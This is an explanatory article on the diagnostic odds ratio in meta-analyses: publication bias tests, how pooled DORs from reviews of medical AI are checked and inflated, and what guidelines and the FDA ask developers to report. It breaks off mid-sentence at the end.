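The effective sample size (ESS) of a study with 100 patients and 100 healthy people is 200. With 9,900 healthy people instead of 100, it rises only to 396, because the extra healthy people add little to the precision of the DOR. Deeks' test fits a line to the log DOR against 1/√ESS, weighting each study by its ESS, and checks whether the slope differs from zero.

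Deeks and colleagues compared the tests in simulated meta-analyses of 20 studies with no publication bias, where a test at the 5% level should wrongly detect bias 5% of the time. With a strict threshold and a true DOR of 231, Egger's test did so 25% of the time and the new test 3.9%. When only 5% of the people in each study had the disease, the rates were 34% and 3.6%. They also applied both tests to 14 real studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the legs. Egger's test found strong asymmetry (*p* = 0.006), largely because of two average-sized studies with very high DORs, while the new test found none (*p* = 0.89).

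The main limitation of Deeks' test is low power. When the true DOR varies between studies, as it normally does, this and similar tests often miss real bias, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that no studies are missing. *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis* (2022), another simulation study, recommends against using any test based on regression or rank correlation in diagnostic reviews, because these tests either produce too many false positives or have too little power.

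A significant result is also hard to interpret, because small studies may have recruited different patients or used better methods. Deeks and colleagues point out that large diagnostic studies can be the weaker ones, for example when researchers take old results from a clinical database for a large study but recruit patients carefully for a small one. The extent of selective publication is unclear too, since a typical accuracy study reports no *p*-value that could discourage its authors from publishing.

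The choice between Egger's and Deeks' tests for publication bias affects the result. Van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, applied both to 92 published meta-analyses. The two tests agreed on significance in 66% of them, which is no better than chance given how often each was significant. Among reviews that reported their own test results, Egger's test had detected bias in 37% of analyses and Deeks' test in 7%.

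If studies really are missing, the pooled DOR may suffer less than the pooled error rates. Deeks and colleagues simulated reviews in which half of all studies went unpublished, for four different reasons:

| Studies most likely to be missing | Pooled DOR | Pooled sensitivity | Pooled specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 87% | 86% |
| Low sensitivity | 44 | 94% | 75% |
| Low specificity | 46 | 75% | 94% |
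| Low Youden's index | 46 | 88% | 87% |
| Low area under the ROC curve | 53 | 90% | 88% |

When studies with low sensitivity are missing from a meta-analysis, the remaining studies tend to have looser thresholds for a positive result. Pooled sensitivity is then too high and pooled specificity too low, but these errors largely cancel in the DOR, so the missing studies affect it less. A clinic that relied on the pooled sensitivity of 94% would still expect the test to detect more cases than it does.

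### Cochrane's current advice

According to Glas and colleagues, Cochrane's methods group endorsed the Moses–Littenberg approach in 2003. Since 2007 it has recommended hierarchical models. The code that accompanies the current edition of Cochrane's *Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (version 2.0, 2023) fits the bivariate model in several statistical packages. Where the code reports a DOR, it calculates it from the pooled sensitivity and specificity. In the 2010 edition, Cochrane told reviewers to check for missing studies with Deeks' test instead of Egger's and warned them that Deeks' test has low power, according to van Enst and colleagues.

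Reviewers also have to decide whether to report a summary point or a summary curve. JBI, an Australian organization that publishes guidance for systematic reviews, bases the choice on whether the studies used the same threshold. If they did, the summary point gives an average sensitivity and specificity that a clinic could reproduce by using that threshold. A curve is less misleading when the thresholds varied, because the average then doesn't correspond to any particular threshold.

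Studies can differ widely even when the summary point is well estimated. *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Takwoingi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a Cochrane training exercise, uses 65 studies of a rapid malaria test. The bivariate model gives a sensitivity and specificity of 95% each, so the DOR is about 356, with a 95% interval of 226 to 560. That interval describes only the average. Based on the model's estimates of how much studies differ, the true DOR in 95% of settings would lie between about 14 and 8,900, and sensitivity between 67% and 99%. Cochrane's review software can draw this spread as a prediction region around the summary point, but it can't fit the model, so reviewers have to run the analysis in another program and paste in the results.

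## What diagnostic odds ratios have shown about medical AI

Systematic reviews of medical AI often report a pooled DOR alongside the pooled sensitivity and specificity. Most of these reviews cover deep learning, a kind of AI that learns to recognize patterns from large numbers of labelled examples, usually images.

Two early reviews covered medical images of every kind. Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) found 82 studies, but only 25 tested a model on data from outside the original sample, and only 14 of those also asked clinicians to read the same cases. In those 14, AI and clinicians were about equal, with sensitivities of 87.0% for AI and 86.4% for clinicians, and specificities of 92.5% and 90.5%. These figures imply DORs of about 83 for AI and 61 for clinicians. Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) included 503 studies and warned that inconsistent methods could make the models look more accurate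 than they were.

Newer reviews tend to cover a single disease. Many use the bivariate model and report results from tests at outside hospitals separately, which makes their DORs easier to check, though some DORs still fail when checked.

### Retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the retina and typically refer people whose damage is at least moderate ("referable" retinopathy).

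*The efficacy of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* (Alqahtani, Alshareef and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies with 214,463 patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Approaches in Developing Countries* (2025) covers 21 AI studies from low- and middle-income countries and separates referable retinopathy from retinopathy of any grade. The last column of the table gives each DOR recomputed from the pooled sensitivity and specificity.

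| Review and target | Studies | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Published DOR | Recomputed DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alqahtani and colleagues | 18 | 87.7% (87.0–88.4) | 90.6% (90.4–90.8) | 154 (80–297) | 69 |
| Developing countries, any grade | 11 | 89.0% (84.5–92.4) | 90.0% (83.2–94.2) | 73 | 73 |
| Developing countries, referable | 18 | 93.3% (89.0–96.0) | 90.3% (87.1–92.8) | 131 | 130 |

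The developing-countries review used the bivariate model, and its DORs match the recomputed ones to within rounding. Alqahtani and colleagues reported a DOR more than twice what their sensitivity and specificity imply.

They describe their method as a bivariate model too, but the narrow intervals suggest otherwise. Sensitivity in their studies ranged from 72% to 100%, and I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, was 97%. A model that allowed for such differences would be very unlikely to estimate the average to within 0.7 percentage points. Merging all the patients into one table would give an interval that narrow. The most likely explanation is that the software merged the counts for sensitivity and specificity but averaged the DORs study by study. Merging can halve the DOR, as the example of the two hospitals with a DOR of 81 showed.

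The subgroup results also suggest a mix of methods. Pooled sensitivity was 93% both in studies that used only retinal photographs and in studies that added a second kind of scan, but it was 87.7% overall, and an average can't be lower than both of its parts. Similarly, the overall DOR was 154, higher than the 135 in each subgroup. A reader can conclude that these systems separate patients well, but neither 69 nor 154 is a reliable estimate of how well.

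Some errors are simpler. The abstract of the same review gives the DOR as 0.94, which would make the AI worse than chance, apparently because two numbers in a list were swapped. *Deep learning-based optical coherence tomography and retinal images* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a "pooled sensitivity" of 1.88, although sensitivity can't exceed 1. In the body of the paper, 1.88 is the odds ratio for young people with diabetes completing an eye exam when AI was available, which doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy.

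Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the EyeArt Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Retinopathy*, pooled 17 studies of one commercial product. Their log DOR of 3.96 (3.54 to 4.39) converts to a DOR of 52 (34 to 81). They found no significant heterogeneity in the DOR, although sensitivity and specificity varied between studies. This pattern would be expected if clinics differed mainly in how readily the system flagged a patient, which is when pooling DORs works best. However, the lack of significant heterogeneity is only limited evidence that the DORs were similar, because DORs from single studies are so imprecise that real differences between them are hard to detect.

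Both larger reviews found problems with the underlying studies. In the developing-countries review, about 40% of studies had a risk of bias in how they selected patients, and I² was about 80%. Alqahtani and colleagues rated 13 of the 18 studies they reviewed poor on patient flow and timing, which includes whether patients were left out of the analysis. They also found signs of missing studies, but they used Egger's test, which often gives false alarms with DORs.

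A DOR also needs a yes-or-no result, but many retinal models assign one of five grades. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of such models and reported sensitivity for each grade instead. Sensitivity was 95% for healthy retinas, 72% for mild disease and 76% for severe disease. A single DOR for "retinopathy" would not have shown the lower sensitivity for mild disease.

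### Cancer on images

DORs for cancer tasks are often lower. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Deep Learning for Detecting Axillary Lymph Node Metastasis*, reviewed models that look for breast cancer spread to the lymph nodes of the armpit, a question that surgeons otherwise answer with a needle or an operation. The review covers 28 studies and 20,811 patients, of whom 7,123 had spread. The bivariate model gave these results:

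| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR (95% interval) | Recomputed DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% (76–84) | 85% (80–88) | 22 (16–30) | 23 |
| Ultrasound | 79% (72–84) | 86% (79–91) | 22 (15–33) | 23 |
| MRI | 78% (71–83) | 82% (76–87) | 16 (11–25) | 16 |
| CT | 90% (78–96) | 88% (84–92) | 68 (24–196) | 66 |

The recomputed values agree with the published ones. A DOR of 22 is well below the value of about 100 that Whiting and colleagues suggest for effective classification. A model with these error rates would miss one in five women whose cancer had spread.

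The estimated DOR for CT is three times that for ultrasound, but only four studies used CT, and none tested its model at an outside hospital. The interval around the CT estimate is wide and includes values that are also plausible for ultrasound.

Wang and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low for all 28 studies, which is hard to accept. They classified every study as case-control, the design that tripled the DOR in Lijmer and colleagues' data, but also stated that every study enrolled patients consecutively, which conflicts with that label. If the studies enrolled a consecutive series of women with breast cancer and then divided them by lymph node status, the label is wrong and the low rating is defensible. If the label is right, the DOR of 22 may be too high. Wang and colleagues also rated the risk of bias from the reference standard as low, although none of the studies described how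 pathologists interpreted it.

A second cancer review has the same kind of mismatch as the retinal data, but smaller. *Performance of MRI-based deep learning models* covers models that identify triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive subtype, on MRI. Across nine groups of patients, sensitivity was 83%, specificity 87% and the DOR 26.5 (13.9 to 50.8). The sensitivity and specificity imply a DOR of 33, while dividing the pooled likelihood ratios, 6.47 and 0.24, gives 27. The reviewers therefore probably pooled each measure separately. Sensitivity and specificity from one fitted model always give the same DOR as the likelihood ratios from that model, so a gap too large to be due to rounding is a warning that the measures may have been pooled separately.

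### Diagnosis by language models

Reviews of large language models mostly report the share of correct diagnoses instead of a DOR. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI with physicians. According to a summary in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, the review covered 83 studies and found an average accuracy of 52.1% for the AI, level with non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points below experts.

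*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* pools 28 evaluations from 17 studies and reports an accuracy of 59.4% (48.8% to 69.2%), with an I² of 94.5%. In *Multimodal large language models for oral lesion diagnosis*, a common measure is whether the right answer is among a model's first few suggestions. On one mixed set of mouth lesions, ChatGPT-4o's first suggestion was right in 38% of cases, and its first five included the right diagnosis in 84%.

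These studies don't report a DOR because they typically give a model a case description and ask what the patient has. If the patient has gout and the model answers "septic arthritis", the answer is a false negative for gout and a false positive for septic arthritis. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, there is no single table of four counts, and often no healthy group either. The studies use accuracy instead, but accuracy depends on which cases the researchers chose, so 52% on one set of cases can't be compared with 59% on another.

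When the question is yes or no, a DOR is available. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* includes a bivariate meta-analysis of eight studies on depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicidality. These are its pooled rates and the DORs they imply:

| Model | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Implied DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% (38–97) | 77% (52–91) | 16 |
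| GPT-3.5 | 70% (13–97) | 96% (95–96) | 56 |
| GPT-3 | 61% (33–82) | 94% (88–96) | 24 |

The newest of the three models had the lowest DOR, but this is not good evidence that it was worse. The reference standards ranged from questionnaires to psychiatrists' diagnoses, and the prediction interval for GPT-4's sensitivity (the range expected in a new setting) ran from 2% to 100%. All three models are also long out of date.

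The DOR can show that a language model performs poorly even when its sensitivity is high. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested GPT-4o on wrist X-rays from 500 children with fractures and 500 without. GPT-4o detected 427 of the fractures, a sensitivity of 85%, but also flagged 428 of the children without one. Its DOR was 0.98 (0.69 to 1.40), so its answers did not help identify which children had fractures. A conventional image model trained for the task had a lower sensitivity, 75%, but a specificity of 89% and a DOR of about 24. Comparing sensitivity alone would have favored GPT-4o, the worse system. The result applies to a general-purpose model from 2024 used without any training examples, and is weak evidence about later ones.

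### AI compared with clinicians

Dividing the AI's DOR by the clinicians' DOR gives an RDOR, and a value above 1 favors the AI. Four of the recent reviews allow this calculation. The first two are the retinal review by Alqahtani and colleagues and the breast cancer review. The third, *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, covers tears in the body's main artery on CT. The fourth, *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, covers telling a tumour from an inflamed pancreas.

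| Task | AI: sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity | AI DOR | Clinicians' DOR | RDOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 88% / 91% | 75% / 94% | 154 | 82 | 1.9 (0.7–4.8) |
| Lymph nodes on ultrasound | 79% / 86% | 65% / 75% | 22 | 6 | 3.7 (2.2–6.2) |
| Aortic dissection | 93% / 89% | 79% / 92% | 117 | 42 | 2.8 (0.9–8.6) |
| Pancreatic cancer | 88% / 88% | 77% / 80% | 54 | 13 | 4.0 |

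The RDORs and their intervals are calculated from the published results, except that both pancreatic DORs come from the pooled error rates. The intervals are rough because their calculation assumes that the AI and the clinicians assessed separate groups of patients.

All four ratios favor the AI, but only some of the comparisons are fair. In the aortic and pancreatic reviews, AI and clinicians assessed patients from the same studies. In the retinal review, the table of studies lists doctors' error rates for only four of the 18, so for most of the patients the AI assessed, there were no doctors' results to compare. The breast cancer review has the same weakness, because it compares 14 studies of AI on ultrasound with seven clinicians from four studies. Wang and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether AI surpasses experts.

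In two of the four tasks, the AI also had a different balance of errors. For aortic dissection, it missed 7% of cases, compared with 21% for clinicians, and raised slightly more false alarms. This could be a good trade for a tear that can kill within hours. But part of the AI's higher sensitivity could come from a lower threshold. The RDOR of 2.8 is a better measure of whether the AI distinguishes patients with dissection from those without it better than clinicians do, and its interval includes 1, so there may be no difference.

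One of the studies in the retinal review is a sharp example of how the DOR can hide differences between readers. It involved 521 American patients:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ophthalmologists | 20.6% | 99.8% | 129 |
| Retina specialists | 59.5% | 98.9% | 132 |
| EyeArt | 96.4% | 88.4% | 204 |

The generalists found about one in five patients with disease and the specialists found three in five, yet their DORs are practically equal because the generalists' false alarm rate was only 0.2%. In the pooled data, generalists have a higher DOR than specialists (120 against 57) despite their lower sensitivity (62% against 75%). Alqahtani and colleagues rely on sensitivity when they conclude that AI can considerably outperform generalists. Sensitivity is the right measure for a screening programme, but their DORs do not support that conclusion.

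Hospitals may also use AI to help doctors instead of replacing them. In one study from the breast cancer review, three radiologists reading MRI scans alone had sensitivities from 65% to 75% and specificities from 71% to 84%. With the AI's help, their sensitivities rose to 77–83% and their specificities to 81–90%. False negatives and false positives both became less common, so a change of threshold can't explain the improvement.

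### Internal and external validation

Developers usually start with internal validation, which tests a model on patients set aside from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation uses patients from elsewhere. Besides the breast cancer review, two others report both. *Diagnostic accuracy of CT-based radiomics for predicting occult lymph node metastasis* covers the use of radiomics, a technique that turns a scan into a long list of measurements, to predict hidden spread of early lung cancer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, reviewed 29 studies of models for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues.

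| Task | Internal DOR | External DOR | RDOR, external to internal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer spread, all images | 26 | 16 | 0.62 (0.34–1.13) |
| Ultrasound only | 23 | 23 | 1.0 (0.4–2.3) |
| MRI only | 21 | 10 | 0.48 (0.23–0.98) |
| Lung cancer spread | 19.6 | 7.8 | 0.40 (0.23–0.69) |
| Lupus | 180 | 104 | 0.58 |

(The lupus DORs come from the pooled error rates.) In these reviews, the DOR typically falls by 40% to 60% outside the original hospitals, though ultrasound models for breast cancer showed no loss. Sensitivity and specificity fall by much less. For lung cancer, which had the largest drop in DOR, sensitivity fell from 85% to 72% and specificity from 78% to 75%. For lupus, sensitivity fell from 92% to 90% and specificity from 94% to 92%, which was enough to lower the DOR by two-fifths.

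Most of these comparisons are indirect, because the models tested externally are not all the same as those tested internally. Teams that arrange an external test may also be more careful than most. If so, the true loss for a typical model would be larger than the table indicates. Results also vary widely around the average. In the lupus data, the prediction interval for sensitivity at a new site ran from 32% to 99%.

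External tests are still uncommon. Only 9 of the 29 lupus studies (31%) had one, almost the same share that Liu, Faes and colleagues found in 2019. Five of the 41 retinal grading studies that Yan and colleagues reviewed had external or multicentre validation. Two of the triple-negative breast cancer studies tested their models externally, but the reviewers couldn't reconstruct the counts from what the studies had published, so the pooled DOR of 26.5 comes entirely from internal tests.

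### Sources of inflated ratios

Studies of AI often produce several tables of results, because one team may test five algorithms on the same patients or one algorithm on three groups. Alqahtani and colleagues treated such tables as independent studies, and the breast cancer review did the same with 40 tables from 28 studies. Treating the tables as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow, because testing five algorithms on the same 200 people doesn't provide as much information as testing 1,000 people.

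Whether including every table from a study raises the DOR depends on which tables the reviewers would otherwise have kept. The lupus review's main analysis uses one table per study, preferably from an external test, and excludes models that researchers chose afterwards because they had performed best. A separate analysis includes all 124 tables. For deep learning, the main analysis gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%, a DOR of about 250. Using all the tables gives 89% and 92%, a lower DOR of about 93, presumably because studies also report their weaker algorithms.

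Keeping only the best table from each study raises the DOR. As a check on their main result, the breast cancer reviewers kept one group of patients per study, the one with the highest Youden's index. The DOR rose from 16 to 22 for MRI and from 22 to 24 for ultrasound. The check was meant to remove one bias, but selecting the best result introduced another, as the reviewers partly acknowledge.

Researchers can create the same bias within a study by choosing the threshold with the same data they use to report accuracy. If this raised the retinal model's reported sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points, the average in the small depression questionnaire studies, a true sensitivity of 83.6% would be reported as 90%. With specificity unchanged at 90%, the DOR would rise from 46 to 81.

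The choice of patients can matter even more. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using ultra-widefield fundus imaging for retinal detachment* gives the counts for 11 test sets of models that look for a detached retina, an emergency that can cause blindness. The DORs range from 39 to about 79,000. One of the highest, 39,601, comes from a test set of 200 cases and 200 people without a detachment. The one population screening study had 6 cases among 6,222 people, and its model found three of the cases, for a DOR of 200. The balanced set probably had clearer cases as well as more of them.

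Leaving out poor photographs enriches a sample too. The developing-countries review pooled results only for images good enough to grade. In one study it describes, between 15% and 38% of handheld photographs taken without dilating the pupil were too poor to assess for retinopathy. Suppose 15% of photographs are unusable, equally often in people with and without referable disease, and the clinic refers everyone with an unusable photograph to be safe. Sensitivity rises from 93.3% to 94.3%, but specificity falls from 90.3% to 76.8%, and the DOR drops from 130 to 55. A clinic would get the second set of figures because it can't leave those patients out.

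Finally, when results are very good, the error cells contain almost nobody. The test set with 200 detachments had one missed case and one false alarm. The next table varies the number of missed cases while keeping the false alarm and the group sizes fixed.

| Missed cases (of 200) | Sensitivity | Specificity | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 39,601 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 19,701 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 13,068 |

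A second missed case halves the DOR, although clinicians would not notice the difference between the two models. The 95% interval for the DOR in the first row is about 2,500 to 640,000.

The DOR can mislead even when studies are pooled. *Conventional small-bowel capsule endoscopy reading vs proprietary artificial intelligence auxiliary systems* compares doctors reading video from a swallowed camera with and without AI help. Across four studies, sensitivity was between 75% and 89% without AI and between 93% and 100% with it, while specificity did not change. The pooled log DORs were 7.4 without AI and 10.3 with it, which convert to DORs of about 1,600 and 30,000. The improvement in sensitivity is large and clinically important, but an 18-fold rise in the DOR describes it poorly. The prediction interval for the DOR with AI runs from about 80 to about 10 million.

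### From a pooled ratio to a screening clinic

The DOR of 130 for referable retinopathy from the developing-countries review is one of the more trustworthy figures in this literature. Interpreting it for patients requires a realistic prevalence. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* describes 1,051 consecutive adults with diabetes whose clinic photographed their retinas in 2025, of whom 25 (2.4%) had referable retinopathy.

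At that prevalence, 240 of every 10,000 people screened have referable disease. With the pooled sensitivity of 93.3% and specificity of 90.3%, a typical system finds 224 of them, misses 16 and wrongly flags 947 other people. The PPV is 19%, so about four in five people the system refers do not have referable disease. The NPV is 99.8%, so about one in 550 people it clears has referable disease.

Another system could have the same DOR with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 99%. It would wrongly flag only 98 people and its PPV would be 58%, but it would miss 104 of the 240 patients.

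Published predictive values can also mislead a clinic. Alqahtani and colleagues report that a positive AI result raises the probability of retinopathy to 85%. With their LR+ of 12.6, the probability before the test must be about 31% to reach that figure. In the clinic with 1,051 patients, 17.6% had retinopathy of any grade, so the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability to 73%.

The clinic's own AI system, DAIRET, did worse than the pooled figures on false alarms. It flagged 271 people, including all 25 with referable disease, for a PPV of 9%. For referable disease, the DOR is infinite without a correction and about 160 with 0.5 added to each cell. A single missed patient would have brought it down to 76. If retinopathy of any grade counts as disease, the DOR on the same photographs is 25 times lower, at 6.4, with a sensitivity of 59.5% and a specificity of 81.4%. Most of the retinopathy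 in this clinic was mild, and the system missed 75 of the 160 mild cases.

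## What guidelines and regulators ask developers to report

Reviewers often pool DORs, but developers who follow current guidance have little reason to report one. The DOR does not appear in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on diagnostic tests or in the main checklist for prediction models. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assesses 32 measures and calls the DOR "inadvisable".

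### Two criteria for a good measure

Van Calster and colleagues consider models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and they judge each measure by two criteria.

First, a measure should be proper, which means that a model giving wrong probabilities of disease cannot score better on average than one giving the correct probability for every patient. A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best average score, semi-proper if some wrong probabilities can tie with them, and improper if wrong probabilities can score better. The AUROC is semi-proper because it uses only the order of the probabilities. Dividing them all by 100 would leave it unchanged, although no patient would then reach a threshold of 10%.

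The second criterion is a clear focus. A measure should either describe a model's statistical performance or assess the decisions that follow from it, and if it assesses decisions, it has to account for the harm done by false positives and false negatives. The F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, fails this criterion because it ignores true negatives. This gives some errors more weight than others without anyone having stated how harmful each kind is.

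Van Calster and colleagues also want measures to be easy to interpret, but they don't rate them on this, because it depends on what a reader already knows. Glas and colleagues preferred the DOR to Youden's index because of this kind of familiarity.

Seventeen of the 32 measures meet both criteria. The DOR meets the second, focus, but not the first. Even the pass on focus is a little generous, because the DOR has a built-in way of weighing missed cases against false alarms.

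All 11 measures based on the confusion matrix fail the first criterion, including sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, so the DOR's failure is less serious than it sounds. A threshold of 10% implies that one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, and none of these measures takes this into account. Van Calster and colleagues still accept sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with NPV, as a description alongside better measures, and they consider the predictive values more practical. Accepting these pairs but not the DOR is reasonable, because a reader who has both error rates can weigh them by the harm of each error and the prevalence in her own setting.

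### How a wrong model gets a higher DOR

Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, about 30% of whom have the disease. The threshold is 10%. They compare the true probabilities with ten distorted versions, four of which appear here. Net benefit is given as net true positives per 1,000 people.

| Probabilities used | DOR | Youden's index | MCC | Net benefit |
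|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 8.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 231 |
| Log odds raised by 0.75 | 13.6 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 229 |
| Log odds divided by 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 229 |
| Log odds doubled, then lowered by 1 | 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 161 |
| Pushed towards 0 or 1 from the prevalence | 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 183 |

The second and third rows have much higher DORs than the true model. Raising the log odds by 0.75 turns a risk of 5% into one of 10%, so the distorted model flags everyone whose true risk is above about 5%. It flags about 97% of people, compared with 88% for the true model. Raising the log odds this way is the same as lowering the threshold, which increases the DOR here because the DOR tends to rise near extreme thresholds when scores are roughly normal.

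It also misses only about one case per dataset, so sampling error inflates the average DOR. Calculating directly from the simulation's formula removes that error, but the wrong model, with its raised log odds, still has a higher DOR than the true model (about 12 versus about 7).

Choosing the distorted model loses two net true positives per 1,000 people. That is about half of the true model's advantage over flagging everyone, which would already give 227 without a model.

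Youden's index and the MCC do worse here. The model with the highest Youden's index has a net benefit of 183, and the model with the highest MCC has 161. The DOR does less harm partly by luck. The model with the highest DOR flags almost everyone, which does little harm when a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm. If false alarms counted more than missed cases, choosing that model could do a lot of harm.

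Properness matters most when someone uses a measure to choose a model or adjust its probabilities. A developer who reports the DOR of a finished product isn't making that choice, although a hospital comparing several products might be.

### A worked example with ovarian tumours

Instead of the DOR, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the estimated probabilities in people with and without the disease. Calibration is the agreement between estimated and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with an estimated risk of 20% have the disease.

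Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. The data come from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so they also recalibrated it, which raised most of the probabilities. The table shows both versions at the commonly recommended threshold of 10%. The error counts after recalibration are calculated from the published rates.

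| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours missed (of 434) | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms (of 460) | 164 | 269 |
| Sensitivity / specificity | 95% / 64% | 98% / 42% |
| PPV / NPV | 72% / 94% | 61% / 96% |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Youden's index | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DOR (95% interval) | 37 (25–69) | 43 (24–119) |
| Net benefit per 1,000 women | 443 | 444 |

Recalibration finds 13 more malignant tumours but produces 105 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra tumour found. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine, so the change is barely worthwhile, and net benefit rises by about one per 1,000. The DOR happens to change in the right direction here, rising from 37 to 43, while Youden's index falls sharply. But the rise in the DOR doesn't show how close the decision was, or that 105 more women might have unnecessarily extensive surgery.

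The DOR does help distinguish a change in threshold from a loss of discrimination. Specificity drops by 23 percentage points, which might look like a serious decline in the model, but the DORs are similar and their intervals overlap almost completely. That fits a model whose scores separate patients as well as before but whose effective threshold has moved. The AUROC is a more reliable check, because recalibration preserves the order of the patients and so can't change it.

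Van Calster and colleagues find no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading when a disease is rare, and they rate the MCC as inadvisable. Chicco and Jurman, by contrast, want the MCC to replace the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues also advise against measuring only part of the area under the ROC curve, which Pepe and colleagues suggest for screening. They argue that a minimum acceptable specificity depends on prevalence and sensitivity, so there is no sound way to fix it in advance.

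They are equally critical of choosing a threshold by Youden's index, and think the choice should depend on the medical consequences of each error. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which corresponds to accepting 19 false alarms for each malignant tumour found, to 40%, which corresponds to accepting 1.5.

### Reporting checklists

Reporting checklists are meant to make researchers describe what they did. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 main items for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Under this checklist, researchers should name every performance measure they used and explain why they chose it, justify any threshold, and give results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

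The checklist's examples are kinds of performance (discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness), not specific measures. In the glossary, Collins and colleagues note that researchers typically measure discrimination with the AUROC. They don't mention the DOR in the main text, and they say they are not prescribing how to evaluate a model. A study could therefore report a DOR and still comply, as long as its authors explained the choice.

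The checklist is mainly for models that don't generate text or images, though Collins and colleagues think many of its principles also apply to models that do. Developers of diagnostic language models therefore have less specific guidance.

In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The project's plan, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, says an AI-specific guideline was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence on diagnostic AI without one, which made studies hard to appraise and compare.

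The general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies is *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), which has 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, these include the definition of cut-offs or result categories, the handling of missing results, and accuracy estimates with confidence intervals. Under STARD's first item, researchers should identify their work as an accuracy study by naming at least one measure, such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values or the area under the curve.

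Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, a review of 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, found that the studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five cited STARD in their methods.

A consortium of more than 70 experts produced *Metrics Reloaded* (2022), a framework for choosing measures for medical image analysis according to the problem, since not every measure suits every problem. For example, if a model marks suspicious spots on a scan, researchers can count the tumours it found, the tumours it missed and the spots it marked wrongly, but not the places where it correctly marked nothing, because a scan has no fixed number of places. Without this count of true negatives, they can't calculate specificity or the DOR. Van Calster and colleagues exclude such tasks from their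 recommendations for the same reason.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) applies to companies seeking permission to sell a test with a positive or negative result in the United States. It is not legally binding. The FDA recommends reporting:

- the full two-by-two table
- sensitivity with specificity, or both likelihood ratios, with 95% confidence intervals
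- an ROC plot and histograms of the scores, if the result comes from an underlying number
- results for each site and for relevant groups of patients
- the number of people tested, left out and given an unclear result.

Companies may add predictive values. The FDA also asks them to report each measure as both a fraction and a percentage. Fractions avoid rounding errors in the DOR.

Anyone can calculate a DOR from the table. In the FDA's example, a new test is positive for 44 of 51 people with a condition and 1 of 169 without it. Sensitivity is 86.3% (95% interval 74.3% to 93.2%) and specificity is 99.4% (96.7% to 99.9%). The DOR is 1,056, with an interval of about 127 to 8,800. Sensitivity and specificity show that the test misses about one in seven people who have the condition but almost never gives a false positive. The DOR doesn't show this difference, and it is estimated far less precisely.

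(The likelihood ratios need care. In the FDA's glossary the formulas for the positive and negative ratios are the wrong way round, so a company that copied them and divided one by the other would report a DOR of 1/1,056.)

The FDA does criticise one kind of single-number summary. It discourages companies from relying on overall agreement, the share of people for whom two tests give the same result, and illustrates why with two tests compared against an older, imperfect one:

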